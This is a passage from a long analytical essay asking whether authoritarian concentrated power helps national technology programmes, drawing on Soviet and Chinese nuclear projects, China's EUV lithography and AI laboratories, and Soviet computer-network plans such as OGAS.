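Hymans calls Nie a brilliant manager and a canny political survivor who found ways to keep interference from above away from his staff. Hymans also points to a struggle inside the regime between a faction around President Liu Shaoqi, which wanted government by rules and offices, and a faction around Mao, which wanted personal rule. The nuclear programme made exceptional progress when Liu's side was stronger and ran into serious trouble when Mao's was. Mao's enthusiasm for the bomb both helped and hurt the programme. Hymans thinks a leader's passion helps only if institutions are strong enough to turn it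 into encouragement and supplies instead of orders about the work.

Matthew Fuhrmann replies that the Soviet and Chinese cases do not fit the link Hymans draws between a state's institutions and its leaders' respect for scientists. Both countries' leaders respected their nuclear scientists, as Hymans says a successful programme requires, yet Fuhrmann judges both regimes to have been neo-patrimonial. The respect must then have come from something other than the state's institutions, and Hymans does not always explain what.

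Gaurav Kampani finds more political interference in China's bomb project than in Saddam's, although China's succeeded. He thinks the difference was that Chinese scientists worked in a more professional system. He also cites China's submarine-launched missile, which was fully exposed to Maoist politics and failed. Hymans's theory can explain that failure, but it doesn't explain as well why the missile took nearly two more decades to complete after Mao, when institutions were stronger and foreign technology was easier to get.

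The dates only partly support Hymans's factional account. Liu was influential in the early 1960s, when the fission bomb made its fastest progress. He had fallen from power by the time of the hydrogen bomb, but its designers had tested the principle in December 1966, so most of their work came before the worst disorder. The satellite fits the account least well, because engineers finished and launched it after Liu's death, when Mao's side was dominant. Protection by Zhou and the army better explains the progress made in those years.

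That partly supports the case for concentrated power. Zhou could seal off a ministry with one order because nobody outside the leadership could object, but the ministry needed protection because Mao, who faced even fewer limits on his power, had set the country's students and workers against its institutions. China's weapons scientists depended on a few senior men staying in favour, and by 1968 one of those men, Nie, was under attack.

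### When the police are the customer

Authoritarian leaders can help a technology along by protecting it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses facial recognition in China to examine another way, in which the regime buys a product that keeps it in power and the purchases make the sellers more inventive.

They took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They searched almost three million government purchasing contracts and found 28,023 in which police forces and other public-security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms. Of the 7,837 firms on their list, 14 per cent won at least one such contract. To measure innovation, they counted the new programs and major upgrades that each firm registered with the industry ministry.

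The economists looked at how purchases of surveillance technology changed within each prefecture (a unit roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings) after unrest there, and allowed for nationwide changes in each quarter. Comparing cities that buy a lot of the technology with cities that buy little would be misleading, because the cities differ in many other ways.

Something else, such as a local boom, could still cause both unrest and purchases. To address this, the study looks at unrest linked to the weather. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but has no obvious effect on police budgets, so purchases that follow weather-driven unrest are probably a response to the unrest itself. Because weather alone predicts local unrest poorly, the study combines 18 weather measures with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, and uses an algorithm to choose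 the best predictors.

The results come in three steps:

- **Unrest leads to purchases.** A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a quantity varies, raised police purchases of facial-recognition AI in the next quarter by about 0.20 standard deviations. The weather method gives a larger figure, between 0.35 and 0.38.
- **Purchases reduce unrest.** Where the police had already built up a stock of this technology one standard deviation larger, weather that favours protest had about a quarter less effect. Combined with a larger stock of surveillance cameras, the reduction was about half. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect.
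- **Purchases increase innovation.** Firms that won a first police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more programs over the next two years, a rise of 48.6 per cent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Winning such a contract also roughly tripled the chance that a firm began to export.

The estimates for innovation are less firm than the others. Firms that win police contracts may differ from other firms, so Beraja and colleagues also compared them with firms that won contracts from other government bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The advantage ranged from about four programs to about ten, depending on the method, and one of the low estimates is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The split between commercial and government programs is also rough, because the software that sorted them by type of customer was right only about 72 per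 cent of the time.

The number of programs is a poor measure of their importance. The economists acknowledge that most of the products they count are small improvements on existing technology, and that they cannot tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI. The second limitation matters because China's lead in facial recognition had not carried over to language models when ChatGPT appeared. That is what one would expect if police demand had pulled the industry in the wrong direction, though it does not prove that it did.

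The same mechanism probably does not drive frontier models. Police contracts give a facial-recognition firm a steady income and access to huge quantities of the data it needs most. A company that trains a language model needs text, computer code and above all compute, and a city police force can offer little of these. The regime's interest also differs, because facial recognition does one thing that the police want, whereas a general-purpose model will answer questions that they don't want people to ask.

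Beraja and colleagues say that many technologies would not benefit in this way, and that China's progress in AI does not rest mainly on repression. They also point out that American military research has had similar commercial benefits. Their study is therefore good evidence against the claim that autocracy always stifles innovation, but weak evidence that autocracy will produce the best general-purpose models.

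### The chipmaking machine

China's nearest current equivalent to the bomb projects is its attempt to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to print the smallest features of advanced chips onto silicon. A laser turns tiny droplets of molten tin into a hot plasma that emits the light, and a series of extremely smooth mirrors directs it onto the chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to China. In 2018, Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block sales, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

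In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. According to Asia Times's account of the report, the machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, was coordinating a network of firms and state institutes involving thousands of engineers. Reuters's sources compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

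The methods resemble those of the early Soviet bomb project more than original research. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* reports that former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse engineering, using parts from older ASML machines available second-hand. Ground News' *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a summary of the Reuters story, adds that about 100 recent graduates worked on taking components apart and copying them. It also names Ding Xuexiang's Central Science and Technology Commission as the overseer. If that is right, the project has a patron at the top of the Party, as the Soviet and Chinese bomb projects did.

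The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The mirrors are a particular difficulty. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* describes the trouble Chinese engineers have had matching the optics of Carl Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years".

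The news in 2026 has mostly concerned components and an older type of machine. In July China began producing its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source. The company claims that 90 per cent of it is Chinese-made, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its output is only 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use sources of roughly 250 watts or more. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production and that the main obstacles are power and long-term stability. The headline of Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is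 a fair summary of the position that month.

In November another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million) for its own light source, with a Singaporean fund as the main investor. The founder claims the prototype is already good enough for inspecting chips and developing the light-sensitive coatings used to make them, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The prototype is not yet a lithography machine. Because start-ups and foreign investors are involved, the wider EUV effort is also less of a closed state operation than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests.

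So far the project shows that China's leaders can gather people and money around a single technical goal, but not yet that they can reach it. ASML delivered its first demonstration EUV machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers started mass production with EUV only in 2019. If China makes usable chips on its own machine by 2030, about five years after its prototype, that will strongly support the view that concentrated power gets priority programmes done. If it misses that date, the cause may be the optics rather than politics, and foreign restrictions forced the project to start with salvaged parts.

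### Do we remember only the successes?

People who praise concentrated power tend to cite programmes that worked. The Soviet atomic bomb is famous, but the Soviet leadership also backed a Moon rocket that never flew successfully. China's submarine missile programme overlapped with its hydrogen bomb programme under the same government, but it comes up far less often in speeches about national greatness.

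Hymans's list of 17 nuclear weapons efforts is a fairer test, because it includes the failures and because a government that makes a dedicated effort to build the bomb usually cares about it a great deal. Eleven of the 17 countries had authoritarian governments for most or all of the effort. Four of them succeeded: the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and North Korea. The other seven were the list's six failures and Iran, whose project was still open. An authoritarian leader's wish for a bomb was therefore not enough, since only four of these ten completed efforts succeeded. Pakistan could arguably be left out of the four, because an elected government started its project.

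A defender can answer that some of the six failed programmes never had real protection. Gaddafi, for example, gave his scientists money but not a working administration. This answer has some merit, but it becomes circular if we call a programme protected only when it succeeds, so protection has to be visible before the result is known. Beria's committee and Zhou's commission meet this standard, since both existed years before the explosions they were meant to produce. Iraq's failure is harder to explain by a lack of protection, because its programme made little progress even in the years when Saddam backed the scientists and left them alone.

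The list also leaves out what each project took from the rest of the country. A project that takes the best engineers, scarce metals and food from a starving country may reach its goal and still be wasteful. Nobody can say how many other Soviet or Chinese projects failed because the bomb programmes took the resources they needed, since officials had no reason to record those failures.

A more modest version of the argument holds. A large state with capable institutions and many trained scientists can complete a priority programme despite terrible politics if its leaders protect the people doing the work. China today has far more of those resources than Stalin or Mao had.

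### Reproducing a technology or discovering one

The programmes that best support this view were also attempting something another country had already done. In 1945 the Soviet Union knew that an atomic bomb worked, and it soon knew in detail how to build one. China had less to copy for its 1964 atomic bomb, though it had received years of Soviet help. Its physicists apparently had to design the hydrogen bomb without a foreign blueprint, but they knew that a workable design existed.

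Political interference does less harm once a solution is known, because a programme then has less need to change course. Suppose there are four plausible designs for a machine, only one works, and each takes a year to try. A laboratory that is free to abandon failures will need two and a half years on average. If a ruler picks one design and forbids the others, his laboratory has a one-in-four chance of succeeding after a year and will otherwise never succeed. But if a foreign rival has already shown which design works, both laboratories will choose it and finish in a year.

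A known goal also makes bad news harder to hide. A minister may not understand plutonium chemistry, but he can see whether a bomb explodes, and he can compare his scientists' progress with what foreigners had achieved at the same stage. In original research nobody has a reliable timetable, so it is harder to tell excuses from real difficulties.

A known design removes only one source of failure, however, and reproducing it isn't easy, as Iraq's failure with a wartime American method of enrichment showed. Published knowledge may not be enough, as the trouble with the EUV mirrors shows, because much of the skill lies with suppliers who have spent decades learning how to polish and measure them.

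Chinese AI laboratories have so far often followed the work of others. In some cases they could read the method in a published paper. Almost all leading language models, American and Chinese, are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In other cases they could see the result but not the method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and kept the details of its training secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and published an account of how it had trained it.

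That looks more like China's hydrogen bomb than the Soviet atomic bomb, because DeepSeek's researchers knew what was possible but had to work out how to do it. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on answers from OpenAI's models, which, if true, would make the case somewhat more like copying. DeepSeek has made original contributions too, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs, so it is a follower on only some advances.

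The comparison with bombs fails over time because AI models become outdated much faster. A Soviet copy of a 1945 bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949, but a Chinese copy of the best model of 2022 would be of little use in 2026. A follower in AI has to catch up again every few months, and if it wants to lead, it must eventually choose among ideas that nobody has tested. It then loses the advantage of a known answer, and a wrong order from above does more damage.

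The work that a state can speed up by decree is also different in AI. In both bomb projects, the slowest and most expensive task was producing uranium or plutonium, which required mines, power stations and enormous plants. Compute is the nearest equivalent in AI, and the government can order data centres and fund work on an EUV machine much as Beria's committee ordered reactors. It can do far less to help a researcher decide how to train the next model, and in China that researcher usually works for a private company.

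## The case that China's company-led AI does not fit the old pattern

Saddam had one bomb programme, and when Hussein Kamel took it over, no rival laboratory in Iraq could carry on without him. China's leading AI models come from several companies that compete for customers, researchers and chips. If one of them backs a bad idea, the others gain. People who hold the third view conclude that the history of single state projects predicts little about Chinese AI, because to do the kind of damage Kamel did to Iraq's centrifuge work, a government would have to give every company the same bad order.

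### Where the laboratories got their money

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, uses mathematics and AI to choose its investments. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer from Zhejiang University, co-founded it. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* describes how High-Flyer stockpiled Nvidia processors before the American controls of 2022 and built a computing cluster with them. In 2023 Liang used the fund's profits to start DeepSeek, which later trained its models on that cluster. He had the money and chips that a new laboratory needs most, without having to persuade a ministry to supply them.

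DeepSeek first raised money from outside investors in 2026, when it took in more than $7.4 billion at a valuation of over $50 billion. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, Liang owned nearly 90 per cent of the company before the deal and put in about $3 billion himself. Most of the other investors had to invest through a partnership he manages, and they cannot sell for five years.

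The state got better terms than the other outside investors, but its investment was small. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, relaying a report by The Information, says that the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights and the only one free to sell early. The fund put in about $150 million, which is 2 per cent of the money raised and would buy roughly 0.3 per cent of the company at the round's valuation. Mint's sources said the fund had planned to invest far more and had at one point hoped to lead the round.

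BGR instead describes a second round worth about $15 billion, 27 per cent of it from state-owned sources. It also lists the same $150 million from the national fund, so it may be mixing up two deals. If the 27 per cent is right, the state has a much larger financial interest in DeepSeek than the first round suggests.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can pay for AI out of their other businesses. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong. ByteDance is privately held, mostly by foreign investors, and gets most of its revenue from advertising. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) puts AI investment by Chinese technology companies such as these two in the tens of billions of dollars, compared with $8.2 billion for the national AI fund.

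Moonshot and Z.ai have no such income. According to Forkast, Moonshot has raised $3.5 billion, apparently in part from state-backed investors. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Investment companies owned by several Chinese cities bought stakes in it before it went public in January 2026.

The companies are also less separate than they look. Alibaba has reportedly invested in the start-ups Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, paying partly in credits for its own cloud service. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang points out in The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* that these credits tie the start-ups to Alibaba's computers. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have made similar investments in American laboratories.

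In a joint report led by the Homeland Security Committee (2026), two US House committees claim that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and stay in business with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. The committees want Congress to back American competitors, so they have a reason to stress Chinese subsidies, but the claim is plausible for the start-ups. A company that cannot cover its costs has to keep its backers happy, which gives the state influence even where it owns few shares.

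### What the state supplies and what the firms decide

Haiqing Yu explains the arrangement with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". In Yu's account, the stage consists of electricity, data centres, chips and trained people. Beijing plans power stations and data centres together, and its procurement rules guarantee Chinese chipmakers a minimum number of customers. Schools and universities train people to use the machines.

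Yu calls this arrangement "managed pluralism" because many firms try different products, and some of them fail, under conditions that the state created, governs and can change for all of them. It falls between a market, where the government mostly enforces general rules, and a ministry, where the government assigns the work.

Zhang and the business scholar S. Alex Yang describe something similar, but compare the state to a digital platform such as an app store. Subsidies draw companies in, regulation governs how they deal with each other, and exit controls make it hard to leave. They note on interest.co.nz that competition in some Chinese industries has been so fierce that the government stepped in to restrain it. Beria's First Chief Directorate probably never had to restrain competition of that kind.

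Within these limits, the companies make the decisions that matter most to research. They choose whom to hire, which models to train and whether to publish them. Liang recently promised his investors that DeepSeek would keep pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or beat human thinking, though some wanted more effort on products that earn money. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told staff in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves, Mint reported in September. The government can still set a target. When the American company Anthropic produced Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it but left them to work out how.

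Cheng and Lim find that local governments get AI companies to follow national goals mainly by offering money rather than giving orders. They also doubt that the state's data gives Chinese firms a great advantage, because legal and institutional restrictions limit what agencies can share and companies often have good reasons to use other data. That doubt is in some tension with the facial-recognition study by Beraja and colleagues, though police video may be an exception to their argument.

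The state's contribution is easy to overrate because its most impressive parts are not the ones in short supply. Yu sees China's surplus of electricity as a foundation for training models, and talent as its "ultimate trump card". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, disputes both points in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She argues that cheap power lets China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced processors and memory it lacks. On talent, she cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

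China also has AI projects that look more like the old pattern. The Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, treats the institute as part of a top-priority Party effort to reach AGI. According to CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development*, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Wuhan is working with Huawei and a local development zone on AI that learns by acting in the physical world.

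China's best-known language models came from companies rather than state institutes. That fits the third view, but the comparison is loose because the institutes were partly pursuing other kinds of AI. If large language models turn out to be a dead end, the state's decision to pursue alternatives will look wise.

### Does it matter who is first?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, makes a country more powerful only as ordinary firms in many industries learn to use it. That takes decades, and the country that leads in invention may not gain the most. Germany was ahead in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and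 mechanised production through more of its economy and grew faster. Ding thinks this spread depends more on a large supply of competent engineers than on a few brilliant ones.

On this argument, China could do well with models that are some months old, so political damage to its leading laboratories would hurt it less than if it had to be first. American Affairs describes a similar view, that AI is a general-purpose technology much like electricity, as perhaps the most influential in China. RAND reports that by 2030 Beijing wants a $100 billion AI industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

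Ding's argument gives Beijing no reason for optimism, however, because he has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. Officials' adoption of DeepSeek's models in 2025 suggests why this might be so. The Carnegie Endowment describes a rush of projects by state-owned companies and local governments, many of them deep in debt, and attributes it partly to officials' wish to attract investment and look competent. An official who installs a chatbot to impress his superiors can report success as soon as it is running, even if nobody uses it.

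The argument is also weaker if AI starts to speed up its own development. Nobody could use an electric motor to invent a better motor within months. If AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, as Tang hopes, a late start could set a country back far more than it did with electricity. Johnson's evidence that Party planners are pursuing AGI suggests that some of them have considered this.

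### How far behind are the models?

Mahmood (2026) testified to a House committee in April that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, citing Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines scores from many tests into an index of general capability. The lag is the time between the first American model to reach a given score on that index and the first Chinese model to match it.

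The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months. This differs from a comparison of Chinese and American models because, although most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, some American developers also release open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

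Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a lower estimate, claiming that the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. That is hard to reconcile with Qian's more recent account, in which Epoch's index shows China nowhere close to catching up. Chinese researchers told Mint in September that they trail American laboratories by months or more.

The gap may be smaller in particular skills. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber attacks on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee infers that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. However, five months is only slightly less than six, and a model's performance in one skill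 is a poor guide to its performance in others.

A lag of about half a year therefore seems the best rough estimate for general ability. It covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any that companies on either side keep private. It also measures time rather than ability, so if progress speeds up, a steady lag of seven months would mean a growing gap in ability.

### Why a small gap is not an acquittal

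Even if China trails by only half a year, its politics could be doing much harm, because the lag is the net result of several causes, some of which reduce it. Suppose the chip shortage adds six months, domestic politics adds four, and copying from American models takes off three, for a total lag of seven months. The lag would also be seven months if the chip shortage added ten, politics added nothing, and copying took off three. Nobody can tell these two cases apart by testing the models.

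Copying could explain an important part of Chinese companies' progress in AI. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. A developer can train its own model on such answers, a technique known as distillation. How much progress this explains is disputed, but to the extent that it works, it lets a Chinese company keep up even if its own research is in trouble.

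The lag also has plenty of causes that need not involve the Party. Qian reports that DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Researchers with few chips also have less freedom to try new ideas. Politics may contribute slightly, for instance when a scientist decides not to move back to China, but these figures do not show how often that happens.

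Politics could also do harm that a country hardly notices while it is following others. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now works at Tencent, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that Chinese researchers prefer safer problems. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that Chinese teams can reproduce a method within months once somebody has proved that it works, but that few people want to explore questions that may have no answer. He blamed the economy, the business environment and culture. A speaker at a public event in Beijing could hardly have blamed the Party, so we can infer little from his not mentioning politics.

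### Private by permission

Critics of the third view reply that these companies are private only as long as the Party allows it. Beijing showed its power when it cracked down on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, and in 2021 a state-backed firm took a 1 per cent stake in an important ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, the authorities in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its managers. They also told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

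In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but the government wants more oversight when a company transfers the technology itself. An account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Whether Liang can keep his promise to continue publishing DeepSeek's technology thus depends partly on officials.

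The Chinese state has the final say over its AI companies, as critics argue. But Stalin also had the final say over Kurchatov, and the Soviet bomb succeeded partly because he and Beria mostly left the physics to physicists. Whether political control stalls a programme depends on how the state uses it. So far, the Chinese state has mostly used its power to control who invests in the companies, what they export, where their staff travel and what their models may say. There is much less evidence that officials dictate how the companies design their models.

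Competition protects China against a bad decision by one manager, but not against a bad rule that the Party imposes on all of them. The third view is therefore convincing about Kamel's kind of interference and much less convincing about national policy.

Success may also bring more interference. The Carnegie Endowment finds that since 2017 China's leaders have loosened control over AI when they felt technologically weak and tightened it when they felt strong. After ChatGPT, the final rules on generative AI were milder than the first draft, but DeepSeek's R1 has since restored the leaders' confidence. If this cycle continues, the companies' freedom will become less secure as China catches up, although a weak economy gives Beijing a reason not to tighten control.

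### What if Beijing merged the laboratories?

The most drastic order would be to end the competition. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines this happening in mid-2026. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research, and the best researchers gradually join a collective led by the fictional company DeepCent, sharing their data, methods and compute. Most new chips go to a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. The project still trails the Americans by about six months, so Chinese spies steal the leading American model in early 2027.

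The public evidence from 2026 points the other way. Z.ai listed its shares in January, and DeepSeek was preparing to list in Shanghai and planned to file late in the year, according to Forkast. The state fund settled for a small part of DeepSeek's first round. The national computing network links data centres but does not merge the companies that use them. In November the House Homeland Security Committee still described several Chinese developers with separate products and licences. A secret plan would leave few traces, so this evidence covers what Beijing has done, not what it may be considering.

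The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing has less need to seize AI companies because it can already steer them through model registration, data rules, procurement and access to compute. It could also take over a single model without changing who owns the company. In one of the hypothetical scenarios in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours of it.

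The main gain from a merger would be larger training runs. An analysis by Ding, cited in *The Race for Global Domination in AI*, found that four American technology giants had together invested over eight times as much in data centres and related infrastructure as China's seven leading internet companies combined. If each country's total were split evenly among its companies, a typical American giant would invest about 14 times as much as a typical Chinese one. Merging all seven Chinese companies would greatly narrow that gap, but the merged company would still invest only about half as much as one American giant.

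Even this overstates the benefit of a merger. A large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, but the companies' chips are in different places, come from different makers and are busy serving customers, so the government could not simply combine them. It could get some of the gain without a merger by sending new chips to whichever laboratory looked most promising, though officials would then have to pick the right one.

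China's losses from merging its laboratories would be harder to count. Suppose five laboratories each try a different approach to a problem, and each has a 30 per cent chance of solving it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. A merged laboratory that put everything into one approach would need to raise its chance of success from 30 to 83 per cent to match that. Real laboratories copy each other, so the advantage of having five is smaller. A wise director could also keep rival teams going inside one organisation, but he would have to defend the apparent waste to his superiors every year.

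A single national project would also deprive the leadership of a way to check what it hears. At present, if Z.ai says that a problem cannot be solved and Moonshot solves it, everyone can see that Z.ai was wrong. The head of a national project could blame the chips, and the leadership could check his claim only against foreign models.

The Cairo Review adds that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and start working for the officials above it instead of its users. Many of these researchers could earn far more in America, and a forced merger would give them another reason to leave, though the government might stop them. Beijing seems to understand the risk, since its policy documents stress pay, support for private firms and the freedom to move between companies and institutes. China's leaders might accept the risk anyway if they thought an American laboratory was about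 to take a permanent lead, and they would then be deciding in a hurry.

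## Rivalry between ministries and design bureaus

Ministries, provinces and state companies would have to carry out any merger of the AI laboratories that China's leaders ordered. Each agency has its own budget, staff and patrons, and its head may lose some of them when another agency takes charge. That gives agency heads a reason to resist, even though a dictatorship ought to be good at carrying out mergers because nobody can appeal to a court or a parliament against the ruler's decision.

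Beria's committee and Zhou Enlai's commission show that dictators can make their agencies cooperate on a nuclear bomb. Soviet attempts in the 1960s to build a national computer network and a Moon rocket went much worse, and quarrels between agencies are a large part of the usual explanation for both.

### Kitov's two letters

Anatolii Kitov, an army engineer, became head of the Defence Ministry's first computing centre in 1954. He had discovered cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, in a secret military library while Soviet ideologists still condemned it. The most detailed account of what he did next comes from Kitov and Kitova, who are hardly neutral, since he is Anatolii's son and she is the daughter of Anatolii's colleague Viktor Glushkov.

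In January 1959 Kitov wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing that the government manage the economy with computers and gradually join them into one national network. Leonid Brezhnev, then one of Khrushchev's senior colleagues, liked the letter and set up a commission to study it. The leadership accepted everything in it except the network. Later that year, according to *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012), Kitov became the first person anywhere to propose a nationwide computer network for civilian use.

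That autumn Kitov sent Khrushchev a bolder plan, known as the Red Book, for a network of computing centres that would serve both the armed forces and the economy. He reasoned, according to the historian Slava Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, that military computers would be mostly idle in peacetime, so economists could use them until a war broke out. The armed forces did not want civilians using their machines. Kitov had also criticised the existing system of management, and the authorities expelled him from the Communist Party and removed him from his post at the computing centre.

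This was mild by the standards of Stalin's time. Kitov kept working, and in the 1960s he was chief designer of a computer system for the ministry that made radio equipment. But he had been the country's best-placed advocate of a shared network, and he no longer ran a military computing centre.

### Glushkov's plan for the whole economy

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962 on the orders of Aleksei Kosygin, deputy head of the government. His project became known as OGAS, from the Russian initials for "all-state automated system". To prepare for it, Glushkov studied more than a thousand factories, mines, railways, airports and government offices.

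In the Soviet economy, planners in Moscow decided what factories should produce and which materials they would get. They depended on reports that came up through the ministries, often late and often flattering to their writers. Glushkov wanted computers to collect the figures and test different plans before the government chose one. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay by the historian Benjamin Peters, describes the aim as "electronic socialism". The state would still plan the economy instead of leaving decisions to market prices, but it would do so faster, and perhaps with electronic money.

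The design had three levels, with a main centre in Moscow at the top. Below it, fast lines would connect about 100 large centres in industrial cities, or up to 200 in some accounts. Another 20,000 smaller centres in factories and other organisations would supply the data.

Accounts differ on how centralised the network would have been. Times Higher Education's review of Peters's book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, calls the design rigidly directed. Peters told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon in an interview that Moscow would have kept overall command, but that any two authorised points on the network could have communicated in real time.

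Glushkov put the cost at about 20 billion roubles over 15 years and promised savings five times as large. He also warned Kosygin that the work would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined. Other reformers wanted to give factories more freedom and reward them for profits. By Glushkov's account, they told Kosygin that their reform would cost no more than the paper it was printed on. Kosygin became premier in 1964 and introduced a version of their reform in 1965.

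### The road to the Politburo

Glushkov submitted a draft plan for OGAS to the government in 1964. Vladimir Starovskiy, head of the Central Statistical Administration, attacked it as too complicated and too expensive. Both criticisms had merit, but his agency already collected the country's economic data, and OGAS would have changed who controlled it. The government then sent the draft to Starovskiy's agency and the State Planning Committee for revision, which gave him a chance to rewrite a plan he opposed. The draft remained with the two agencies for years.

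Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. According to The Calvert Journal, Kosygin and the Party leader, Brezhnev, had both promised to back him, but both were absent, officially on state business. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, used their absence to push through a much weaker proposal.

Garbuzov argued that computers were already useful for simple jobs, such as switching hen-house lights on and off, and did not need to be connected in a national network. The BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) repeats a rumour that his real worry was losing influence to the Central Statistical Administration, which by then expected to run the system. Glushkov recalled that Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, admitted the Politburo might be making a mistake but thought the change too revolutionary to attempt at once.

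The leaders' absence from the meeting probably did not decide the matter, because Brezhnev stayed in power for another 12 years and could have reopened the question at any time. From 1968 to 1980 Glushkov sent the authorities a note on computing policy about once every two months, so the leadership cannot have forgotten what he wanted.

A Party congress in 1971 endorsed more computer systems for individual enterprises and ministries, and these spread quickly. Glushkov's institute had already installed one at a television factory in Lviv in 1967, and he proposed a later one, at a radio factory, as the model for nine defence ministries. Elsewhere, each ministry tended to choose its own machines, programs and data formats. This produced what Peters calls a patchwork, in which one ministry's system usually could not exchange information with another's.

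The nine defence ministries did better than the civilian ones. They set up a joint committee on management systems and made Glushkov its scientific head. Soviet agencies could evidently cooperate on computers when they belonged to the sector the leadership cared about most.

### Threatened officials or competing agencies?

Gerovitch argues that computerised planning failed because it threatened officials' power. If a computer works out how much steel a factory needs, the official who used to decide loses his influence over the factory and any favours it brought him. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes how officials at every level stopped the economic reform through endless reviews, revisions and reorganisations. Without the reform, the proposed computer network no longer had a clear purpose. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces how successive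 proposals moved through Party and government offices.

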